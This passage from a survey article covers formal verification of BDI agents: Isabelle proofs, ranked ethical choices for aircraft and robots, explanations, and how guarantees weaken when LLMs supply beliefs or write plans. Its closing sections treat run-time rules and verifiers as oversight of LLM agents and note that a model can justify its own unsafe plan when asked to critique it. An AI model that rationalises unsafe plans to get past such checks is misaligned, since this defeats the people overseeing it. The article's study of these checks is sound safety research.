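All these methods list states, so none can finish if an agent has infinitely many, as when it counts its messages without limit. A proof by induction can still cover every state, by showing that a property holds at the start and that no step can make it false. For example, the message count can never be negative, because it starts at zero and each message adds one.

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, the original paper on GOAL, introduced a logic for such proofs. The logic describes each action with a Hoare triple, {φ} a {ψ}, which means that if φ is true before action a, ψ is true afterwards. *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) formalised this approach in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A person writes the proof with some help from automated tools, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step.

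Induction of this kind proves that something stays true. To prove that an agent makes progress from φ to ψ, it is enough to show two things:

1. Every action either keeps φ true or makes ψ true.
2. At least one action always makes ψ true.

Jensen also assumes that the agent keeps giving every action another turn. The action in the second condition must therefore eventually get a turn, and φ will still be true then unless ψ has already become true.

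Jensen's example agent has five actions and collects a block. The proof joins the triples for five steps: the agent goes to the room, moves next to the block, picks it up, returns to the drop zone and puts it down. It shows that an agent with the goal of collecting the block eventually believes it has done so. The triples assume that each action succeeds. If the block could slip from the gripper, the triple for picking it up would be false and the proof would not apply.

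The general framework takes about 2,400 lines and the example another 1,100, or 220 lines per action. Isabelle checks the example in about a minute, but Jensen says that writing such proofs by hand can be "quite tedious" and does not say how long the work took. The framework handles only one agent and yes-or-no statements, so it could not express the message counter above. A model checker could easily have searched the block collector's few states. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS (2022)* says that the Isabelle work provides high confidence but covers only a subset of GOAL programs.

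An AI system could do much of the writing, and the kernel would check its proofs just as it checks a person's. There appears to be no published example of this for a BDI agent yet. Someone would still have to confirm that the triples describe the real program, especially since Jensen simplified the example by hand from actual code.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What someone must supply or justify | What the result covers | Reported cost |
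|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF alone | An environment model | Every run in that model | Often minutes or hours |
| AJPF with PRISM | Also the probabilities of sensor reports | The chance that a property holds | About 20 s for 408 states |
| LISA with PRISM | A description of the agent and its surroundings, with probabilities | A chance, or a range of chances | About 40 s for 270,268 states |
| vGOAL with NuSMV or Storm | A specification, with probabilities for Storm | Every run, or a chance | Over 7 h for 45,743 states |
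| CAN with PRISM | Probabilities of action outcomes, and a strategy or open choices | The chance of success | — |
| Isabelle/HOL | A correct description of every action, and fair turns | Every run, without listing the states | 1,100 lines for five actions |

A probability is a poor substitute for a yes-or-no check when the fault is in the program. Suppose the aircraft with the 90% radar had its plans in the wrong order and so ignored one warning in a thousand. Its chance of evading a collision would fall from 0.9 to 0.8991, a drop an engineer could easily overlook. A yes-or-no check that assumed a perfect radar would fail, and the counterexample would show which plan the agent had wrongly chosen.

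## Can an agent be shown to break a rule only for a good reason?

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. Its planner returns three options: a field with power lines, a field with people in it and an empty public road. Landing at any of them breaks at least the rule against flying below 500 feet, so the property "the agent never breaks a rule" cannot hold. Researchers have instead verified that an agent breaks a rule only when its other options are at least as bad, according to a ranking that people gave it.

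*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) sets out this approach for BDI agents. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), describes a prototype and the fuel example.

### Ranking the harms

The prototype assumes that the agent's ordinary plans are ethical because they have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. When no ordinary plan applies, or every applicable one has failed, the agent requests new ones from an external planner. The planner labels each new plan with the "ethical concerns" it might violate. The agent ranks these concerns for the current phase of flight, with higher numbers for more serious violations.

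Let nₖ(p) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p might violate. Plan p is more ethical than plan q if, for some rank k,

nₖ(p) < nₖ(q), and nₘ(p) = nₘ(q) for every rank m above k

The agent therefore compares the most serious violations first and moves down the ranks only to break ties. (The published definition names the wrong plan's concerns at one point, but this is evidently what it means.) For the aircraft that is low on fuel, the counts are:

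| Concern (rank) | Field with power lines | Field with people | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding with people (5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Damaging critical infrastructure (4) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Colliding with objects on the ground (3) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying below 500 feet (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Damaging the aircraft itself (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The field with people is the worst option because it alone has a violation of rank 5, even though it violates only two concerns in total. The other two options tie at rank 4, but only the field with power lines has a violation of rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

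Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, breaks ties slightly differently. If the worst concerns that separate two plans are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns is worse. Suppose one plan violates concerns of ranks 4 and 3, while another violates a different concern of rank 4 and two minor ones. The second plan is better than the first under the 2013 definition but worse under the 2023 version, so whoever chooses the tie-break is making an ethical decision.

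### What the checker established

A retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot helped the researchers develop three scenarios: the fuel shortage, a brake failure on the runway, and a head-on encounter with an intruder. The researchers reported model-checking results for the intruder scenario.

In this scenario the aircraft first turns right, as the Rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

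- Turn left, which violates the rule about turning right (rank 2).
- Return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4).
- Make an emergency landing, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4) or objects on the ground (rank 3) and violates the 500-foot rule (rank 2).

The environment model let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so any plan could succeed or fail. For each concern φ, the researchers checked a formula of the form

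□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

where L is a list containing φ and concerns at least as serious. If the chosen plan violates φ, then every plan the agent has not yet tried must violate something on the list. All four formulas held. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

These formulas are weaker than the ordering rule. Suppose turning left has failed and the agent makes an emergency landing before trying to return to base. This is the wrong order, but both plans risk hitting an aircraft, so all four formulas still hold. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

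According to Dennis, the team also ran checks in which the plans had no fixed content and could violate any combination of concerns, and the agent always chose the least unethical plan. This result is stronger evidence about the selection mechanism because it doesn't depend on the details of one emergency. The team also varied which landing sites were available and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a road only if there was no empty field.

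The prototype had no real planner, so the researchers wrote the plans and their labels by hand for each scenario. They also had to give the agent extra beliefs just so that AJPF could refer to its ethical choices. They considered this undesirable because such beliefs could affect how the program runs.

### A robot that predicts harm

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), built a robot that estimates the consequences of its options itself. They put two small humanoid robots in an arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres, with one object designated dangerous and another safe. One robot stood in for a person. The other, which walked twice as fast, went through these steps about once a second:

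1. It simulates walking to each object and estimates how close it and the "person" would come to danger. The simulation assumes that the person walks straight towards an object without knowing whether it is dangerous.
2. If every option leaves the person too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could block the person's path.
3. A BDI agent compares the predicted outcomes and chooses an option.

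For the ranking, the researchers used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting people first, obeying orders second and self-preservation third. They chose these laws because they are simple and well known, but did not recommend them as a real code of ethics.

| What the "person" does | The robot's original task | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | Go to the dangerous object | Went to the safe object |
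| Stands still, having ordered the robot to the dangerous object | Obey the order | Went to the dangerous object |
| Walks towards the dangerous object | Go to the safe object | Blocked the person's path, then went to the safe object |
| Walks towards the dangerous object, having ordered the robot there too | Obey the order | Blocked the person's path, then obeyed |

In a fifth experiment, the robot also preferred blocking points where it would wait longer for the person. It then met the person on their path. Previously, it had approached from the side because the simulation misjudged walking times. But the researchers had also reduced the distance that counted as dangerous, which made a later blocking point acceptable, so the new preference may not fully explain the change.

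Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each experiment, which they describe as representative of several. They give no success rate. The trials show that the robot can work as designed, but not how reliably it would protect anyone.

The researchers then used AJPF to check the agent's choices for every possible result of comparing the options. In slightly simplified notation, the property for obeying orders was

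□((B current(t₁) ∧ P(t₂ ≺ₒ t₁)) → P(t₁ ≺ₕ t₂))

Here t₂ ≺ₒ t₁ means that t₂ follows the order better, and t₁ ≺ₕ t₂ means that t₁ is safer for the person. The robot may therefore choose the less obedient option only if it is safer for the person.

With two options, checking each of the three properties, one per law, took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three options, the researchers gave up on the check after a week. Their environment model had allowed impossible results, such as A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. After they excluded these, the checks succeeded, but each took between 64 and 76 hours and covered 1,708,076 states, more than 14 times as many as the largest AJPF search described earlier.

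The new assumption is reasonable, since distances cannot be circular in this way. It is less clear that three options are enough. Bremner and colleagues argue that they are, because the planner adds three, but in the rescue experiments the robot compared five options, the two objects and the three blocking points. The agent compares options in pairs, so a fault that appears only with five seems unlikely, but the check does not rule it out. AJPF also checked a Java model generated from the robot's Python code, not the code itself.

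### Faithful to the wrong ranking

An agent can correctly follow a bad ranking of violations, as an example in the 2013 paper accidentally shows. When the aircraft's brakes fail, it can turn left and hit runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards an aircraft with people on board. In the text, hitting that aircraft is the most serious violation, and the agent turns left. The ranks are reversed in the printed program, so under the published ordering rule, an agent with those ranks would continue towards the other aircraft. This is probably a misprint, but the agent would have passed a check based on the same reversed ranking.

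The rule also ignores how likely or how extensive a violation is. A remote chance of injuring one person counts the same as certain injury to fifty, and either outweighs any amount of damage to infrastructure. The robot compares distances, but it treats two options as equal if both are beyond a danger threshold. Someone who approved only the order of the laws would miss the effect of such thresholds. Bremner and colleagues point out that a high threshold for the robot's own safety would make it more inclined to protect itself.

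The predicted consequences can also be wrong. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* modelled a forerunner of this robot on a five-by-five grid, and Bremner and colleagues report that the calculated probabilities were very different from those in experiments.

The researchers accept that their proofs depend on the agent's information. In 2016, Dennis and colleagues claimed only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". Bremner and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee correct behaviour in an unpredictable world, but that researchers can prove an agent acts "for the right reasons". The second claim is true if "right" means in line with the ranking.

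Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that approval from the people affected is not enough to justify the ranking. Their example is a program they had developed for a smart home. It followed the principle of double effect, which allows an action with bad side effects if the good outweighs them, but forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Turning on the lights had a value of −1, because it used electricity, and people being safe had a value of 10. If a fire broke out at night, people needed the lights to find their way out. The program ruled out the evacuation because turning on the lights was a bad effect used as the means to a good one.

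Every number and rule in this example looks reasonable, and many people would probably have approved them. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking scenarios with a known right answer, such as "if there is a fire, the house always evacuates". Such checks can catch gross errors, but they don't help when people disagree about the right answer. At first, the developers of the smart home could not even agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate result of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means of escape.

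### Other ways to choose

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) compares several alternatives. One is Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which vetoes any action that violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet. This makes sense for a weapon, which can usually hold its fire, but an aircraft without fuel has to come down even if every option breaks a rule.

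Another system, GenEth, learns principles from ethicists' judgements about cases and takes the size of each benefit or harm into account. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) gives an example for a care robot. One action is preferable to another if it scores at least two points better on preventing persistent immobility, provided that it scores at most one point worse on honouring commitments and at most two points worse on doing good to the patient. A tiny difference in the top concern therefore can't outweigh everything else. But someone still has to assign the scores, and the ethicists' cases may not cover the robot's situation.

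More recent proposals focus on how to write and check the rules. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, a mathematical model of processes, to represent ethical decisions based on risk. Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*, address whether social, legal and ethical rules are correct and well formed. This kind of analysis could show that two rules contradict each other, but not that a consistent set of rules has bad priorities.

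### "Why did you do that?"

People usually explain deliberate actions by citing desires, beliefs and "valuings", meaning what they prefer, according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). A BDI agent stores much of this information already. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes how to build an answer from the same three elements. Applied to the aircraft that landed on a road, the method might produce:

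- Desire: the agent had the goal of landing.
- Beliefs: fuel was low, there was no safe landing site and the road was empty.
- Valuings: the agent preferred the road to either field.

The agent needs a record of its past states to answer such questions later. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a method that searches a log of an agent's mental states and actions for the beliefs and goals behind an action. Bremner and colleagues' robot logged its beliefs, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison, so they could trace why it chose a particular blocking point. An earlier version combined everything into a single score, which made its decisions much harder to follow.

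An explanation of this kind can accurately describe how the agent chose and still repeat a false belief. It can also cite the ranking without giving any reason to accept it.

Even a simple question can have a long answer. In one example from *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, an agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee, and the full answer to why it fetched the card has six parts. The answer can be shorter if the question names an alternative. If an operator asks why the aircraft chose the road over the field with power lines, the agent can leave out the low fuel, because that was a reason to land at either one.

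The evidence that explanations help users is limited. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the agent's goal. For some actions, it was more useful to mention the condition that made the action possible. The larger study's researchers cautioned that the preferred explanations were also longer and more detailed, which might account for the result. People can also prefer an explanation without understanding the agent any better.

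*Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reviews research on robots in general, not only BDI agents. One study it cites found that a robot's explanations may fail to improve people's understanding or decisions, while another found that offering several levels of explanation did improve comprehension. This suggests giving operators a short answer first and more detail if they ask. Luckcuck and colleagues similarly recommend less detail in an emergency, when reading a full explanation could use up the time needed to prevent an accident.

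## Do the guarantees survive when learned models are added?

A proof about a BDI agent's decisions still holds if a learned model only supplies the agent's beliefs. If the model chooses between plans, the proof holds only for properties that don't depend on the choice. If the model writes new plans or replaces the whole reasoning cycle, engineers can guarantee little beyond what separate checks enforce.

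Agiollo and Omicini reviewed 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI agents or similar designs. Fifty use large language models (LLMs). Eighty-one deal with representing beliefs, planning or both, while only seven deal with revising beliefs and three with filtering intentions. Agiollo and Omicini think this is probably because the neglected steps need verifiable outputs, and most learned models are hard to inspect.

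None of the survey's six research questions is about whether the systems were verified, and Agiollo and Omicini don't count attempts to verify them. Of the 62 papers on planning, 51 describe systems that generate plans, but the survey cites only two that do so in a rigorous symbolic form that a tool could check. Agiollo and Omicini call the verification of such plans underdeveloped. They also include agents whose designers never mentioned BDI, if the agents' parts correspond to beliefs, desires or intentions. Far fewer than 98 of these systems may therefore have a BDI interpreter.

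| What the learned model does | What still holds | What becomes conditional | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies beliefs | Properties of the agent's decisions, given its beliefs | Conclusions about the world | The assumption that perception is always right |
| Chooses between plans | Properties that hold whichever applicable plan the agent uses | Properties that depend on the order of preference | A fixed order that people can read |
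| Writes new plans | Limits enforced outside the plans | Results about the original plans, until a new one runs | An exhaustive check of the whole program in advance |
| Replaces the reasoning cycle | Limits enforced outside the agent | Results about a written plan, if the model follows it | Proofs about how beliefs and goals lead to actions |

### Learned beliefs

Suppose a neural network examines the rover's camera images and supplies the belief `obstacle`. The environment model in AJPF can already deliver or withhold this belief at any time, so □(B obstacle → ◇A stop) holds however bad the network is. The rover will still hit any drum the network misses. A dirty radar causes the same problem, but a neural network's failure conditions are harder to state. Agiollo and Omicini warn that such networks can be overconfident, and suggest storing their outputs as probabilistic beliefs. A probabilistic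 model checker could then use the network's measured error rate, though that rate may not apply in a darker building.

Beliefs can also come from conversation. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) uses an LLM to translate between ordinary language and KQML, a message language for software agents, so people can talk to existing Jason agents without changing the agents' source code. A proof about that code would still apply if it covered every message the translator can send. But if an inspector typed "stay away from drum 4 until I've checked it" and the translator produced an instruction to go to drum 4, the agent could go there even though its code behaved exactly as proved.

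### Learned choices between plans

Several early systems in the survey used decision trees to predict from experience which plan would succeed. A model checker can leave out the tree, let the agent pick any applicable plan, and examine every choice.

The original two-rule rover fails such a check because a learned selector might pick the path plan when the rover should stop. If the path plan also requires that the agent does not believe `obstacle`, the property holds with any selector, even one that keeps learning. However, this kind of check has to search more branches, and it can fail because of a choice that the trained selector would never make.

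This works only if context conditions are exact tests. *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) describes NatBDI, an agent that uses a language model to perform these tests. NatBDI has a real BDI interpreter, with stored beliefs, a plan library and a stack of goals, but its beliefs and plans are English sentences. The plans follow a fixed template. In one plan, if the task is to get the metal pot, and the agent is in the kitchen and sees that the cupboard is closed, it should open the cupboard and take the pot.

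The language model tests a plan's context condition by comparing each sentence in it with every belief. The plan is applicable if each sentence follows from at least one belief. The belief "This room is called the kitchen" should satisfy the condition "you are in the kitchen", for example. If no plan applies, or the chosen plan fails, NatBDI falls back on a policy that it learned by trial and error.

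Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary-school science. They varied the number of plans and the size of the language model, measured in parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

| Version of the agent | Average score for finding a non-living thing | Average score for melting a substance |
|---|---|---|
| No plans, only the learned policy | 0.66 | 0.03 |
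| All plans, 22-million-parameter model | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| All plans, 110-million-parameter model | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| All plans, 355-million-parameter model | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The agent had 30 plans for the first task and 13 for the second. The plans helped a great deal, but the researchers based them on annotated solutions to the same tasks, so much of the improvement came from giving the agent the answers. When a stove was broken, no plan covered the problem and the learned policy was too weak to help.

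The last three rows use the same plans, so the differences between them come from the language model's judgements. A false context sentence also becomes more likely to pass as the agent acquires beliefs. Suppose the model wrongly finds a connection in 5% of unrelated pairs of sentences. With ten beliefs and independent errors, a false context sentence would pass about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To cover such errors, a model checker would have to let every context condition pass or fail at any moment. The repaired rover would then fail its check again, because the test for an obstacle could give the wrong result.

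### Plans written by a language model

An LLM can also fill gaps in the plan library. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, added this to JaKtA, a language based on AgentSpeak with its own interpreter. When an agent has a goal but no applicable plan:

1. It puts the goal into a prompt, along with its current beliefs, the beliefs, goals and actions it could use, and the programmer's descriptions of what they mean.
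2. The LLM returns one or more plans, each with a triggering event, conditions and steps.
3. Ordinary software parses the plans, and the agent adds them to its library and continues.

No two plans may have the same event and context condition. The plans should reuse existing goals and beliefs where these help, and they may introduce new ones, but they must use only actions the agent already has.

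The researchers tested this with an agent that had to reach home on a grid. It could perceive only its own square and the eight around it, and it started with no plans. They ran each of four LLMs five times.

| LLM | Runs in which the agent reached home | Average number of plans written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 |

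LLMs can therefore write AgentSpeak plans that work, but five runs are too few to measure reliability. A model that succeeded 60% of the time would have an 8% chance of five successes in a row. About once per run, GPT-4.1 also used an existing goal in a way that conflicted with the programmer's description of it, although the agent always got home. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

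Plans can meet all four constraints and still be faulty. The paper gives an example of a good set of plans for this task:

- If home is in this square, do nothing.
- If home is in a neighbouring square, move there.
- If home is not in sight, choose a random free direction, move that way and try again.
- To choose a random free direction, take any direction that is free and isn't "here".

The last plan came from a second request to the LLM, because the third plan introduces a goal the agent didn't have. Nothing in the last plan makes the choice of direction random, despite the goal's name. If the interpreter always took the first free direction from a list that begins north, north-west, north-east, west, east, an agent on an empty grid would walk to the northern edge and follow it west to the corner. It would then step east and west forever, unless it had already come within sight of home.

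A model checker could report this loop as a counterexample to "the agent eventually believes it is home". That property would fail even if the choice were random, because in some possible runs the agent never finds home. On a finite grid with no closed-off areas, a randomly choosing agent would eventually arrive with probability 1, so a probabilistic check would be more informative. Ciatto and colleagues leave runtime validation of generated plans to future work.

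Some guarantees don't depend on what a plan contains. If the interpreter rejects unknown actions, and moving is the only action it recognizes, the agent can't do anything else, though it can still move to the wrong place. The program in *Safe-ROS* that replaces velocity commands with zero after a stop signal would also work the same way however the plan was produced.

Results about the original plans are less certain to hold. If the agent requests a new plan only when no existing plan applies, its verified plans run as before until the first request. But the new plan may leave the agent in a situation that the original verification didn't cover. If the agent keeps the new plan, that plan and an old one may later both apply to the same event.

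Engineers could check the enlarged library again. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents* describes a Gwendolen prototype that detects when an action no longer works as described, updates the description and reconfigures the plans that use the action. The prototype does this without an LLM, and AJPF could in principle check the revised program because the plans are in Gwendolen. However, AJPF often takes minutes or hours, too slow for a rover that needs its new plan immediately.

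### When "belief" is only a heading

In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton (2026) has an LLM carry out each phase of the BDI cycle. The LLM produces structured lists of beliefs, desires and intentions, and writes its own plans with postconditions, statements that should be true after the plan has run. Other software could read the lists and test the postconditions. But the LLM decides how one list leads to the next, so there are no fixed rules for a model checker to analyze.

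Other systems have even less in common with a BDI interpreter. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, simulate how trust and cooperation develop among older people. They write each agent's decision as

Act ← BDI(f, B, D, I, S, M)

where B, D and I are its belief, desire and intention, S is its social background, M is its memory and f is an LLM. The beliefs combine facts such as the agent's education with cues from the current round. The model reads this information and generates a decision.

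Organising a prompt this way can be useful. In eight scenarios, the simulated group's choices correlated closely with those of 20 real older adults (r = 0.974), and removing the BDI component reduced the cooperation rate by 71.6%. The information in that component affects what the agents do, but a model checker can't use it to verify their decisions.

AJPF can check `B obstacle` because a BDI agent has a belief store, and fixed rules connect that store to the plans that apply. If the programmer deletes `obstacle` from the store of a Jason agent, and no other belief implies it, no plan that requires that belief can apply. Deleting a line under the heading "Beliefs" in a prompt doesn't guarantee that an LLM will stop acting on that belief, because it may infer the obstacle from another line or act as if it were still there. Ling and colleagues also used a setting that makes the output partly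 random, so the same prompt could lead to different actions.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes a related difference between a classic knowledge base and an LLM. A knowledge base has a "tell" operation that adds a fact to a permanent store, and an LLM does not. If a user tells an LLM that Google has a new chief executive, it can use the name in that conversation, but the knowledge in its network stays the same. The prompt can therefore contradict the knowledge in the network, and no explicit rule determines which one the next action will depend on.

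A checker could instead treat the entire prompt as the agent's state, but a prompt of 1,000 word fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values. The largest AJPF search described earlier covered about 1.7 million states.

### Letting the model suggest and the agent decide

One proposal is to use a learned model for suggestions and keep the decisions in an explicit agent. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues that generative models can propose beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules should govern whether the agent adopts a plan, keeps to it or drops it. His example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of autonomous vehicles:

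1. A battery overheats. The model suggests that fast charging in hot weather is to blame, and proposes collecting more temperature data and running a simulation.
2. A verifier compares the explanation with known types of failure and checks that the proposed steps are allowed. Another component checks the format and preconditions of each command.
3. If the simulated risk is above a set limit, a supervisor component authorises a reversible reduction in power and alerts a person.
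4. If any check fails, the system takes no action and hands the case to a person.

A proof about the part that checks suggestions can cover suggestions nobody has seen yet. The aircraft agent that ranked its emergency options already chose among plans suggested by a planner. Dennis's team checked its choices for plans that could violate any combination of concerns, so the result holds whoever or whatever writes the plans, as long as each plan is labelled correctly. If an LLM wrote a plan to land on a crowded field and labelled the field empty, the agent would rank the plan too highly.

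Nowaczyk's chapter is an argument about design and reports no experiment, but there is some evidence from LLM agents in general. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports on AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules that software enforces during a run. In tests, it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and eliminated hazardous actions by agents that act in physical settings. Each rule added milliseconds of running time. The survey also gives a reason not to let the LLM check itself: a model that generates an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked for a critique.

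LLMs can help prepare the checks. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), an LLM translates a plan from English into a state model and a formula, and a model checker tests the model against the formula. With GPT-5, this method sorted valid from invalid plans with an F1 score of 96.3%, where both missed faults and false alarms lower the score. The model checker is exact, but it checks only the LLM's translation of the plan. *PAT-Agent* (2025) adds a loop in which the LLM uses the checker's feedback to repair its formal model, and reports success on all 40 of its tasks.

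*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle that "agents propose, solvers verify" to large conventional programs. LLM agents infer what each part of the code should do and plan the checks, and an established model checker then carries them out up to a fixed bound. This is a verification result for ordinary software, not for a BDI agent that adopts an LLM's plans. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) call for formal verification of LLM-based agents through the agents' dialogues, but theirs is a position paper.

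The checks can catch only violations of the conditions people have written. If nobody thought to forbid a power reduction while a vehicle is overtaking, the battery agent could slow the vehicle at a dangerous moment and still pass every check. VEC123's fuel fault, described earlier, is a real example of how much depends on the requirements.

This objection is correct, but it also applies to hand-written plans. A single condition can also cover far more cases than a single plan. For example, "Never move forward while believing there is an obstacle" restricts every plan an LLM could write for the rover. Engineers could forbid everything they haven't explicitly allowed, but the agent would then lose much of the flexibility they added the LLM for.

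### Comparison with general models

General models can now do much longer tasks than anyone has tried to cover with such conditions. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 50% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best public models, the time horizon was about an hour in early 2025 and has risen rapidly since. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the model has to work out the steps itself.

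VEC123's Executive could also complete a long task, such as handling a whole flight from one airport to another. But researchers had written its procedures, and it would have no applicable plan if someone asked it to fix a bug in a program. NatBDI had plans for particular science tasks and averaged 0.67 on the harder one. The general models can handle a far wider range of tasks and require people to work out far less in advance.

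However, avoiding collisions only half the time would be unacceptable. The Executive eventually satisfied all 23 of its properties on every run the environment models allowed. A time horizon does not measure how often a model does something forbidden, so it cannot replace such a check.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study that applied model checking to plans on the scale of realistic software tasks, which may involve hundreds of actions. Run-time rules can cover part of such a task. Software can easily enforce "never delete files outside the project folder", but an exact condition for "this repair doesn't break anything that users rely on" is much harder to write.
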